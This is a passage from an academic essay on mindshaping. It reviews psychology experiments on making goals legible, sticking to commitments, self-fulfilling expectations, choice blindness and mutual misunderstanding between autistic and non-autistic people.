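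A risky jump is informative even when it fails. A player who thought the tiles were weak would have gone around the red square, so an observer who sees her try to jump it can infer that she expected to clear it. But this works only if the observer thinks about what she believed. When Ho and colleagues simulated a demonstrator whose audience only counted successful and failed jumps, the demonstrator made more jumps but didn't take extra risks. The human players did take extra risks, apparently because they trusted their observers to consider their beliefs. This is a problem for the primacy thesis, at least for adults, because people here shape their behavior around a mindreading skill they assume others already have.

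In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the goal. Participants could choose how to reach the reward but not which reward to pursue, so the results can't show that anyone changed a goal to make it more readable.

### Predictable timing

People also make themselves predictable when nobody can see what they are doing. In *Making oneself predictable*, Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011) asked pairs to coordinate key presses in a simple reaction task, either at the same time or one shortly after the other. The timing of their responses varied less than when each person did the task alone, and the less it varied, the better the pair coordinated. The researchers found no such link when two people worked side by side on independent tasks.

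Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, used a longer movement. Twenty-four students worked in pairs, each steering a cursor from a spaceship to a planet while avoiding an asteroid belt and trying to land at the same time as their partner. In one condition, a cardboard screen hid the players from each other. In the second, they could see each other and both cursors. Players moved faster and more consistently when hidden, and landed just as close together in time. Among hidden players, those with more consistent timing coordinated better, even after the researchers allowed for differences in speed.

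To find out whether players were responding to each other's movements, Vesper and colleagues shuffled the trials, pairing one player's landing time with the other player's time from a different trial. The landing times then matched less closely in both conditions, but the drop was much larger when the players had been able to see each other. Players who could see each other were adjusting to their partner on each trial, while those who couldn't relied more on being consistent from one trial to the next.

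The hidden players can't have been signaling through their movements, because their partners couldn't see them. They regulated their behavior in advance to match what a partner would expect, which is closer to Zawidzki's picture of everyday self-regulation than an exaggerated gesture is. But they were regulating their timing. Neither had to work out the other's goal, because both already knew where the planet was and that they wanted to land together.

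Predictable action can make a goal harder to recognize. If Omar knew that Nadia wanted the café, he would expect her to take the main path, but he can't infer from seeing her take it that she wants the café. Still, a person can act predictably and make a goal easy to recognize at the same time. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* (2020) describes studies of joint grasping in which leaders made their movements less variable to help a partner predict them.

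### Sticking to a goal when it stops being the best one

Evidence about keeping a goal comes from experiments based on Buridan's ass, a philosophical story about an animal that starves between two equally good piles of hay. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to guide a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally good, equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would sometimes push the character off course and that they would earn a bonus for efficiency, but nobody mentioned intentions or commitment to them.

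On the tenth and last trial, the program replaced the random drift with a planned one. As soon as a student moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character one square the opposite way, which left the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. Even so, 35 of the 50 students (70 percent) continued to the restaurant they had first chosen. A simulated agent that planned only to maximize its reward never did so in 50 runs. The effect size for this difference was 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

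In earlier trials, students also favored their original choice when a random drift left the two restaurants equally far away. They stayed with it in 30 of 41 such cases, whereas the simulated agent chose each restaurant about half the time.

Another experiment, with 20 students, tested whether people would give up options in advance. At certain junctions, one path led to only one restaurant, while another of equal length kept both within reach. A reward-maximizer has no reason to prefer either path, but people tended to choose the one that committed them. Cheng and colleagues compare this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. An onlooker can also see where someone is going once they take a path that leads to only one restaurant.

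These students kept a goal that had become slightly worse, which none of the experiments on showing could have detected. But they were alone, so they can't have done it to help someone in the room. Working out a new plan takes effort, so it may be easier to keep going than to reconsider after every setback. Cheng and colleagues mention this explanation alongside the idea that commitment makes people predictable to others. The effort explanation fits better with the finding that the odds of students standing by a choice rose by about 22 percent for each step they took before revealing it. Cheng and colleagues take the extra steps as a sign of longer deliberation, and someone who has thought longer about a decision has more to lose by reconsidering it.

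### Observed and unobserved

If commitment is partly for other people's benefit, it should be stronger when other people are present. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, tested this in four experiments with the restaurant game, each designed for 50 participants. In the first, people played alone in a private room. In the second and third, they shared the display with another player, controlled by a computer or by a person, who played the same game independently. In the fourth, each participant was the only player, but someone sat diagonally behind them reading a book.

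Participants stuck to their original restaurant more often in all three social settings than when they were alone. This is the best evidence so far that an audience can affect which goal a person keeps. The usual boost that people get from working in company is hard to square with this result. If an audience had only made participants more alert, they should have played more efficiently and switched to the closer restaurant. Instead, being more committed made them worse at the task and could cost them their bonus.

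But an audience can strengthen commitment even when people aren't trying to be readable. Participants may not have wanted to look indecisive, or the observer may have made them more nervous and so less willing to rethink. The observer in the fourth experiment was reading a book and had no need to know where the character was going. A stricter test would vary what the observer can see or already knows. If people stick to a goal to be understood, they should stick to it more when the observer can see the screen and needs to predict their next move, whereas the observer's need to predict them shouldn't matter if they only want to look resolute.

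Other people's presence also affected which goal participants chose. Those who shared the display tended to avoid the restaurant that the other player seemed to be heading for, although the researchers had told them that they didn't need to. Their choice therefore depended on mindreading, since they had to infer the other player's goal. But they chose a restaurant because it was free, not because their choice would be easy to interpret. None of these experiments offered people two equally rewarding goals, one of which was clearly easier for an observer to recognize. A researcher could do this by placing one restaurant on its own and the other next to a third, then checking whether people favor the isolated one only when somebody is trying to guess where they are going.

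Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, suggest that people who commit to a goal in private are performing for an "inner eye", an imagined audience that replaces a real one. This would explain why 70 percent of the students persisted when alone, and why more did so in company. The idea is hard to test, though, because persistence then counts as evidence of an audience whether people are alone or in company.

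The order in which children develop these abilities gives the idea some support. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children as young as three kept joint commitments to a partner. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues studied 50 five- and six-year-olds in *The development of commitment*. According to the 2025 article's summary, only the six-year-olds committed themselves to a future goal of their own. Perhaps children first learn to be reliable for others and later apply the skill to themselves. But the solitary task may simply be harder, since children with better control of their attention did better at it, and a three-year-old with a partner has someone to remind her of what they were doing.

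### People with reasons to hide their goals

Most of these participants had good reason to make their goals clear. Vesper and colleagues told pairs to synchronize, Ho and colleagues paid demonstrators for their partner's success, and leaders in the bottle experiment could succeed only if the follower reached for the same part of the bottle. The results may therefore show only what people do when they benefit from being understood. The restaurant experiments are less open to this objection, since nobody asked the players to communicate and the bonus discouraged persistence, but those players also had no reason to hide their goals.

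The equation for legible action also covers people who want to be misunderstood. For them b is negative, so they look for actions that make an observer less likely to guess their goal. If Nadia were trying to avoid Omar, she would take the main path, which leaves him favoring the library. That path is also two steps shorter than the one that would reveal her goal, so she doesn't have to walk farther to hide it.

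Hiding a goal can also hurt performance. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that football players who try to disguise a penalty kick sometimes miss the target. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* treats such feints as the same skill as honest signaling, and *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* (2024) describes both athletes who exaggerate a kick to inform teammates and athletes who use deceptive movements to disrupt an opponent's predictions. A feint works only because the opponent interprets it as an honest movement. These examples show that people can make their goals easier or harder to read, but not how often they hide them outside sport.

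Rivalry seems to weaken coordination in the laboratory as well. *Response Coordination Emerges in Cooperative but Not Competitive Joint Task* (2018) found that people's responses became coordinated when they worked together but not when they competed. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people doing independent tasks side by side tended to coordinate their responses. People may therefore coordinate without being explicitly told to cooperate, although *Making oneself predictable* found no link between consistency and coordination in that situation.

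The restaurant game is a milder case, because two players who share a display might want the same restaurant, but both can go there. Cheng and colleagues found that participants waited longer to reveal their choice when another player was on the board, but not when someone was just sitting behind them. They interpret the delay as a kind of spontaneous bargaining, in which each player holds back until the other's intention is clearer. Yet the same participants were more persistent once they had chosen. If they had persisted mainly to be readable, they should also have revealed their choice early, when it would have helped the other player most.

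None of these experiments included anyone who could demand an explanation from a person who concealed a goal. The rules of football permit a feint, and nobody in the restaurant game had to explain a late turn. In daily life, a person who conceals what she is doing may have to explain herself to a colleague or a spouse, and McGeer thinks such demands are a large part of what keeps people intelligible.

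## Experiments on attributions that change the person described

In the experiments on showing a goal, the researchers assigned the goals, so they couldn't test whether observers affect what people want. In other experiments, a researcher tells people that they have some trait or preference, or leads someone else to believe they do, and then checks whether the description becomes true. The description usually has to be false or random, because one based on evidence might match the person later only because it was already accurate.

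### Telling children that they are tidy

For *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Miller, Brickman and Bolen tried to stop fifth graders littering. One class heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy people, a second heard repeatedly that they should be neat and tidy, and a third got no treatment. According to Cass (2014), the treatment lasted eight days, during which the second class had a lesson on ecology and littering, while the first class's teacher praised them for not throwing sweet wrappers on the floor. Before the treatment, the experimenters handed out a written assignment, told the children to put it in the bin, and counted how many did. In the first class 15 percent used the bin, compared with 16 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third, so the praise was false for most of the children when the teacher first gave it.

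Afterwards, the children who had been told they were tidy improved the most, followed by those told they should be. Two weeks later, the class told it was tidy had kept its improvement, but the class told it should be tidy had become slightly less tidy than the untreated class. Miller and colleagues suggest that telling a child she ought to be tidy implies that she isn't, whereas telling her she is tidy hides the attempt to persuade her. Cass adds that the children may have come to see themselves as tidy and then acted accordingly.

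Another study tried the same thing with second graders and arithmetic. Repeatedly telling children that they were good at math, or motivated to do well in it, worked better than telling them they should be or leaving them alone. But children who only received rewards for working on math problems also did well. Children like being called clever or tidy, so some of the benefit may have come from the praise acting as a reward and not from the description.

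The littering study also had only one class in each condition. Children in the same room copy each other, and if two or three popular ones start using the bin, the rest may follow, whatever the teacher has said, so the result could partly reflect differences between the three classrooms. The researchers counted pieces of paper, so they couldn't tell whether the children had come to want a clean floor or wanted to keep being told they were tidy.

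*Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) tested labels on individuals. After asking people for a donation, the researchers called some donors charitable and some refusers uncharitable, and gave the others no label. When a canvasser for a second charity came round, labeled donors gave more than unlabeled donors, and labeled refusers gave less than unlabeled refusers. Because Kraut compared labeled donors only with other donors, a difference in their original generosity can't explain the result. Reward can't easily explain why the uncharitable label reduced giving, although people who have just been insulted may be less willing to give.

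### Teachers' expectations

In the best-known study of expectancy effects, *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave children at a Californian elementary school an IQ test. They told the teachers that the test could identify pupils about to make rapid progress, and named about a fifth of the children, whom they had actually picked at random. By the end of the school year, the named children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. Most of the advantage came from the two youngest grades. Named first graders gained about 27 points, compared with 12 for their classmates.

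Critics soon found problems (Rahal, 2026, *Open Social Psychology*). Robert Thorndike pointed out that some of the children's scores were implausibly low, which made him doubt that the test had measured anything. Richard Snow objected that a fifth of the children had never taken the second test, and that the test lacked adequate norms for the youngest, who showed the largest effect. Snow also noted that the teachers couldn't remember which children Rosenthal and Jacobson had named. A teacher could have treated a child differently in September because of an expectation she had forgotten by June, but her forgetting it makes a strong effect less likely.

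Rosenthal and a colleague repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no advantage for the named children, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). The article cites a review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber in which slightly more than a third of the later attempts found a significant effect. That is a low rate for a famous result, but chance alone would produce a significant result in only about one attempt in twenty. Journals' preference for positive results could account for part of the excess.

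The effects also vary a great deal between settings. Jussim's chapter *The Less Than Extraordinary Power of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2019) collects averages from several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The table gives these averages as correlations, and its last column converts each one into two success rates, one for people others expected much from and one for people they expected little from. The conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size and that half of all the people succeed.

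| What the studies tested | Studies | Average effect | Success with high and low expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations of many kinds | 330 | 0.29 | 64.5% and 35.5% |
| Teachers' effect on pupils' IQ | 18 | 0.06 | 53% and 47% |
| Managers' effect on employees' performance | 6 | 0.23 | 61.5% and 38.5% |
| Military officers' effect on trainees | 11 | 0.52 | 76% and 24% |

For IQ, 0.06 amounts to less than two points, far below the gains of Rosenthal and Jacobson's first graders. The effect on military trainees is large. Officers control most of a trainee's day, and they usually don't know the trainees beforehand, so they have little reason to doubt what a researcher says about them. Stephen Raudenbush, who did the meta-analysis on IQ, found a similar pattern in schools, where the false information had more effect when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less. Teachers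 who knew a child well had presumably formed their own opinion and kept to it.

Jussim concludes in *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* that self-fulfilling prophecies occur but are generally "small, fragile, and fleeting", even in Rosenthal and Jacobson's results. He doesn't think they are always small, and Rahal's book cites evidence that low achievers, children from poor families and children from ethnic minorities are more susceptible to them.

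### Separating accuracy from self-fulfillment

A teacher's prediction in October that a girl will do well in May could come true because she was already good at the subject, or because the prediction affected how the teacher treated her. Randomly assigning expectations separates these explanations, because the chosen pupils differ in ability from the others only by chance. But it shows only the effect of expectations that researchers have planted. To find out how much teachers' ordinary expectations matter, researchers measure both the expectations and the pupils' earlier achievement, then test whether the expectations predict anything that earlier achievement doesn't.

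If all three measures are on a standard scale, the correlation between the expectation and the later result has two parts:

correlation(expectation, result) = b + c × correlation(expectation, earlier achievement)

Here b is the difference in results associated with a difference in expectation among pupils with the same earlier achievement, and c is the difference associated with earlier achievement among pupils of whom teachers expect the same. Suppose that b is 0.15, c is 0.6, and expectation correlates with earlier achievement at 0.7. The correlation between expectation and results is then 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.57. About three quarters of this comes from teachers knowing how good the pupils already were, and only the remaining 0.15 could be self-fulfilling.

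These numbers are invented, but the 0.15 is realistic. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), Jussim and Harber estimate the self-fulfilling effect in classrooms at between 0.1 and 0.2, and conclude that expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. Jussim's *Teacher Expectations* (2007) draws the same conclusion from 40 years of research, but adds that the self-fulfilling effects are occasionally large. His *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015) extends the conclusion to how people perceive each other in general.

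The method can err in both directions. A teacher may have noticed that a boy has started doing his homework, which last year's grades can't show. If he then does well, the method counts his improvement as an effect of her expectation, even though she only foresaw it. *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom* (Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem in a study of 1,026 first graders in 64 German classrooms by also accounting for the children's general ability and motivation. Expectations that were too high or too low by this standard still predicted achievement at the end of the year.

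The opposite error, counting shaping as accuracy, matters more for mindshaping. As with accurate stereotypes, other people may have already shaped the trait that the observer describes. Suppose a girl reads well at six because her parents assumed she would love books and read to her every night. Her teacher's high expectation is then accurate, and the method counts none of her parents' influence as shaping. Jussim's finding therefore limits only the effect we can attribute to a particular teacher in a year.

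### How an expectation reaches its target

An expectation about someone can affect them only if it changes how the person who holds it behaves. *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (1974) tested this process in two stages. In the first, Word, Zanna and Cooper had white participants interview black and white job applicants whom the researchers had trained. With the black applicants, the interviewers kept a greater distance, stumbled over their words more, and ended the interviews sooner.

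In the second stage, the participants were white applicants. Trained interviewers treated half of them the way the first interviewers had treated black applicants, and the other half the way those interviewers had treated white applicants. Judges thought the applicants who got the colder treatment performed worse and seemed more nervous. These applicants also sat farther away themselves and thought the interviewer was less friendly.

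Applicants were assigned to a treatment at random, so the treatment must have caused the difference. But Word and colleagues inferred the first interviewers' beliefs about black applicants from the interviewers' behavior, without measuring those beliefs directly. And the applicants in both groups presumably had the same goal, to do well in the interview, and the cold treatment made those who received it worse at achieving that goal.

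People also resist expectations that don't fit them. In *A Battle of Wills* (1984), William Swann and Robin Ely studied interviews in which the interviewer's expectation contradicted the interviewee's self-image. An interviewer might expect someone who thought of herself as reserved to be outgoing, or the reverse. Interviewers and interviewees both varied in how certain they were of their views. The interviewees came to behave as the interviewer expected only when the interviewer was certain and they were not. Those who were sure of themselves behaved in line with their own view whatever the interviewer thought.

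Being able to reply seems to help people resist descriptions that contradict their view of themselves. In an earlier experiment, Swann and Craig Hill had someone tell people who considered themselves dominant that they seemed submissive, and people who considered themselves submissive that they seemed dominant. Those who could reply usually tried to disprove the description, and their opinion of themselves changed little. It changed more among those who could not reply.

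If goals follow the same pattern, expectations should have the most effect on goals that a person hasn't settled. Ron, the cabinetmaker's son, was 16 and had no firm plans when his father began giving him tools. But a woman who raises her hand for the bill already knows what she wants, and she won't start wanting a taxi because a driver misreads the gesture and pulls over. Observers agree most readily about goals like hers. Expectancy effects therefore explain more plausibly how people come to have predictable careers and convictions than how strangers understand a gesture.

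### People who defend choices they never made

Research on choice blindness comes closer to goals because it deals with what people prefer. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced choice blindness in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

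Participants noticed the switch immediately on 13 percent of these trials. Even with every later sign of suspicion included, they detected no more than 26 percent. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of their reasons could only apply to the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. In a later study, Hall, Johansson and colleagues switched samples of jam and tea at a supermarket, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

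A participant who defends a face he didn't choose may not have come to prefer it. He might have been too polite to contradict the experimenter, or have described the face only because he was asked to. To test whether preferences changed, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again between the same faces in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014). After a switch, participants were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected.

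This result avoids a difficulty with older experiments on how choosing affects preference. People often rate something more highly after choosing it, but they may have liked it better from the start. Here, their preference moved toward the option they had turned down. The result could still be biased if researchers look only at the switches that people missed, because someone who barely prefers one face to another is more likely both to miss a switch and to change her mind later for no particular reason. It is therefore safest to compare all the pairs that the experimenter switched with all the pairs left alone.

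The same group then studied political opinions. During the Swedish election campaign of 2010, they asked 162 people how they meant to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The experimenters secretly altered the answers to favor the other side, then asked participants to explain them. As they reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent accepted the resulting overall score. When asked again how they would vote, up to 48 percent were willing to consider switching coalitions. Ordinary polls had put that share at 10 percent or less.

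People who are willing to consider a switch may still vote the same way. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in Argentina in 2017 and didn't replicate this part of the result, finding no change in how people intended to vote. Their participants also felt less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

The evidence for changes in opinion on single issues is better. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested 140 people for *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) and repeated the experiment with 232. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about half of the answers that the researchers had altered. Their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers when the researchers asked again later in the session, and were still different a week later.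 The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

The effect of arguing fits Peters's suggestion that people who ascribe an attitude to themselves feel committed to acting on it, and may acquire the attitude by trying to be consistent. It also resembles McGeer's account, in which people learn to answer for their attitudes and then live up to what they have said. But careful reflection can have the opposite effect. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces and had an interviewer guide participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. The participants caught 80 percent of the switches. Most people seem to know what they chose if they get enough help recalling it.

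Choice blindness also differs from ordinary attribution in the evidence people are given. The participants saw what appeared to be their own choice or handwriting, whereas a friend who says "you've always wanted to live abroad" offers only her opinion, which is easier to reject.

### Short experiments and lifelong shaping

These experiments show that describing people can change them, which is the mechanism Mameli's version of mindshaping relies on. They don't show that this mechanism produces most of the agreement about goals. The studies with the largest samples measured achievement, and others measured tidiness, nervousness or sociability. The choice-blindness experiments did change preferences, but mostly weak ones, and through deception that people rarely encounter in daily life. None of the researchers tested whether observers agreed more about what a person wanted after the attribution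 had taken effect.

Defenders of mindshaping can reply that a short experiment is the wrong test. A child spends years among parents, teachers and neighbors who expect roughly the same things of her, while Miller, Brickman and Bolen had eight days. The strength of this reply depends on how well the effects persist. If each year of a shared expectation moved her by a tenth of a standard deviation and nothing faded, twelve years of school would move her by 1.2, enough to take an average pupil into the top eighth of her year. But if half of the accumulated effect faded every year, the total would never exceed 0.2, however long the expectation lasted.

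Evidence from schools about whether the effects of expectations persist is discouraging for defenders of mindshaping. *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate, Dissipate, or Remain Stable Over Time?* (Alison Smith, Jussim and Jacquelynne Eccles, 1999) followed pupils through to the end of high school. The effects of teachers' expectations in math mostly faded or stayed about the same, with little sign that they grew. But a pupil gets a new teacher nearly every year, and one who underestimates her may follow one who overestimated her. A community's expectations about how a daughter or a diner should behave are much more consistent, and people who ignore them are criticized repeatedly.

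Expectancy experiments also matter less to Zawidzki's and McGeer's accounts than to Mameli's. On the first two accounts, most shaping works through imitation, teaching and correction, none of which requires a false belief about the person being shaped. A mother can teach her son to raise his hand for the waiter without thinking that he already does it. Expectancy experiments need false or random beliefs to separate shaping from accuracy, so they leave out most of the process that Zawidzki and McGeer describe.

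That makes their claim harder to test, and small effects in the laboratory can't count as evidence for large ones outside it. If everyone in a community shares an expectation, the community contains no comparison group, because nobody in it grew up without that expectation. A researcher would have to compare people from communities with different expectations, and test whether those who interpret their own neighbors well are worse at interpreting people from another community.

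## Understanding between people who do not share the same norms

If people understand each other because they have learned the same practice, then people who have learned different practices should misunderstand each other, however well they reason. Suppose a guest has learned that it is polite to clear her plate, and her host has learned that a clean plate means the guest is still hungry. Each time she finishes her food, he serves her more, and she eats that too. Each has misread the other, though neither has reasoned badly. This mutual misunderstanding distinguishes McGeer's regulative view from the idea that people simply differ in how skilled they are at detecting mental states. If only skill mattered, a good mindreader should be able to understand a poor one, even if the poor one couldn't understand her.

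McGeer thinks everyday experience supports the prediction. People have limited success understanding someone from a very different culture who nods, bows or waves in an unfamiliar way, and that person has the same trouble understanding them. Her more dramatic example is autism, which researchers have since used to test the idea.

### Autism and the double empathy problem

Clinicians diagnose autism partly by difficulties in social communication, which psychologists have long explained by a weak ability to work out what others think. They therefore studied how well autistic people understand non-autistic people, but rarely the reverse. McGeer claims that non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people. She cites an autistic 28-year-old who found it incredible that people with better communication skills could overlook the chasm between themselves and an autistic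 person, then blame it on that person's lack of empathy.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic himself, called this the "double empathy problem" in 2012. He argued that the difficulty comes from a mismatch between people with different experiences and outlooks, so it belongs to both. Researchers often take this to imply that autistic people should understand one another well. McGeer's view doesn't imply that, because she says that autistic people don't develop the capacity to think and act by the norms most people share, which leaves open whether they share any others.

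McGeer argues that theory-theory and simulation theory can't easily explain why autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Supporters of these theories usually assume that autistic people have ordinary beliefs and desires, and are only bad at representing other people's. If so, a non-autistic observer should have no trouble detecting what they think. But supporters could drop this assumption. If autistic people differ in what they notice or enjoy, an observer who imagines herself in their place will get them wrong, and they will get her wrong in the same way. Mutual misunderstanding would therefore count against the idea that only autistic people lack a skill, but it wouldn't prove that the cause is a lack of shared norms.

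### Reading faces and triangles

Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016), in *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*, secretly filmed 40 males aged 13 to 21, half of them autistic. A researcher told each one a joke, kept him waiting, described a series of mishaps or paid him compliments. Thirty non-autistic adults then watched silent clips of the reactions, each about seven seconds long, and chose which of the four had happened. They were more accurate for the non-autistic males in every case except the joke, by 0.87 to 1.56 standard deviations. None of the adults had guessed that some of the people filmed were autistic.

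Another 20 viewers rated the autistic targets as less expressive only when the targets were receiving compliments, so low expressiveness doesn't fully explain why they were harder to read. A further 20, who only described what they saw, mentioned thoughts and feelings slightly more often for the autistic targets. Viewers were evidently willing to attribute mental states to them, but had more trouble identifying the right ones.

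Being hard to read may also put people at a social disadvantage. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, found that viewers rated people less favorably when their reactions were harder to read, whether or not those people were autistic. The correlations were 0.58 and 0.63. McGeer would expect this if people treat unintelligible behavior as a fault, although Alkhaldi and colleagues note that the correlation has other possible explanations.

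Sheppard and colleagues tested only non-autistic observers. Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, tested both autistic and non-autistic observers, using films like Heider and Simmel's. Autistic and non-autistic adults used magnets under a table to move two triangles so that they portrayed coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising. Months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults rated how strongly each film portrayed each of the four. Accuracy was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other three. Non-autistic observers were 0.66 standard deviations more accurate with films made by non-autistic people than with films made by autistic people, while autistic observers were about equally accurate with both.

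Edey and colleagues suggest that people interpret movements partly through their experience of their own movements, and they found that the autistic film-makers moved the triangles more jerkily. Before filming, each film-maker had also explained in words how they would portray mocking or coaxing. Other non-autistic people understood the autistic and non-autistic film-makers' explanations equally well. The two groups therefore seem to have had similarly intelligible ideas of what mocking involves but carried them out with different movements, and the jerkiness needn't have anything to do with norms.

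In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a touchscreen with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan. The British results resembled the earlier ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, non-autistic observers scored 15.5 with autistic people's films, and autistic observers scored 14.3 with non-autistic people's films. These scores fit McGeer's claim that the two groups have equal trouble understanding each other. But the non-autistic observers also did worse with autistic people's films of following, searching and dancing, which can be interpreted with little or no thought about mental states. In Japan, neither group of observers found autistic people's films harder or easier than non-autistic people's films.

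| | Non-autistic observers | Autistic observers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if only autistic people lack a skill | Equally good with both groups | Worse than non-autistic observers with both groups |
| Prediction if each group understands its own members best | Better with non-autistic people | Better with autistic people |
| Edey and colleagues | Better with non-autistic people | No difference |
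| Schuster and colleagues, Britain | Better with non-autistic people | No difference |
| Schuster and colleagues, Japan | No difference | No difference |

Autistic observers' lack of an advantage is a problem for the common reading of Milton's account, but less of a problem for McGeer's. The advantage may be missing because autistic people differ so much from one another. In Britain, autistic participants' movements varied more from person to person than non-autistic participants' did.

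The comparison between countries fits mindshaping less well. British autistic observers scored about 8 points higher with films by Japanese autistic people than with films by British autistic people. If a shared upbringing made the films easier to interpret, they should have scored higher with the British ones. Schuster and colleagues suggest that the Japanese autistic participants may have copied movements they expected from non-autistic people, because people in Japan are under strong pressure to conform. But few parents in either country correct how their children move triangles on a screen, so this task may miss most of what people learn from their upbringing.

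### Passing on a story

In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass on a story in chains of eight, as in the game of telephone. According to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, 24 people took part in autistic chains, 24 in non-autistic chains and 24 in mixed chains, where autistic and non-autistic people alternated. The autistic chains preserved the story as well as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost details faster. The result seemed to support double empathy strongly, but it came from only three chains of each kind, and one forgetful person near the start of a chain affects everyone after them.

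In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they had any results. This time they used 54 chains of up to six people, and each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual one. The mixed chains did as well as the others.

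Crompton and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data, and found positive evidence that the type of chain made no difference. The model with no difference predicted the data about 8 times better for the fictional story and about 125 times better for the factual one. The only difference they found, which they hadn't predicted, was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains.

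Participants also rated their rapport with their partners on a scale of 0 to 500. People telling the story gave ratings about 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, and about 33 points higher than in autistic ones. Their ratings were therefore only slightly higher in autistic chains than in mixed ones. Listeners gave ratings about 20 points higher when they knew whether their partner was autistic.

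Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) got another null result in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, in which chains of participants passed on how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. But this isn't an independent confirmation, because the sites, dates and ages match those of the story experiment so closely that the participants were almost certainly the same people.

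Crompton and colleagues suggest that their sample was so varied in age, gender and ethnicity that other mismatches hid the effect of autism. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the results, and it would mean that the effect is small compared with ordinary differences between people. They also suggest that some autistic participants may have been "masking", or working hard to fit in. People who mask regulate themselves by norms their partners can interpret, so if masking is why the study found no effect, the result would be an example of successful mindshaping. But the researchers didn't measure masking, so this is only a possible way to reconcile the theory with a result that went against it.

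A better defense of McGeer's view is that retelling a story is very different from working out what someone wants. The speakers were trying to be understood, in a language both people spoke well, and McGeer accepts that language explains part of people's success in understanding each other. This limits how much the null result counts against her view, and also how much the 2020 study supports it. The remaining evidence comes from silent clips and moving triangles, where non-autistic observers had trouble in some settings but not in others.

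People's beliefs about their own abilities are closer to the two-way pattern. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, non-autistic people rated themselves 1.29 standard deviations better than autistic people did at reading non-autistic minds. Autistic people rated themselves 0.20 standard deviations better than non-autistic people did at reading autistic minds, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

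### Similar and flexible mindreaders

Apperly applies the idea to everyone. He thinks some adults read minds better than others because "we are not shaped equally", meaning that people learn different expectations and norms. He therefore predicts that similar people read each other more easily and that better mindreaders are more flexible.

Apperly's results come from a test called the Birmingham Advanced Mindreading Stories. *A new measure of social understanding in adolescents and adults* describes how young people from varied backgrounds helped create the stories. The researchers tried them out on 300 people, then collected data from 2,612 adolescents and adults at three points over nine months. Similarity between the participants and the stories' authors influenced the scores. Apperly reports support for both predictions in a 2026 conference abstract, but the abstract doesn't give the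 size of either effect or specify which kinds of similarity mattered, so it is too early to say how much of people's skill depends on being alike.

Apperly and colleagues expect flexible mindreaders to change their background assumptions between settings and to consider more possibilities when they are unsure. For example, a teacher from a quiet family may need to learn that a pupil who shouts at his friends isn't always angry. She can learn this without starting to shout herself, just as the South Africans in the coordination games could predict that a British partner would name the BBC. This suggests that people can understand a practice they don't share if they know enough about it.

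### Learning what other minds are like

Similarity could also help people understand each other for reasons unrelated to shared norms. A person who simulates others will do better with people like herself, whatever made them alike. In *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) offer another explanation, in which observers learn what the minds around them are usually like.

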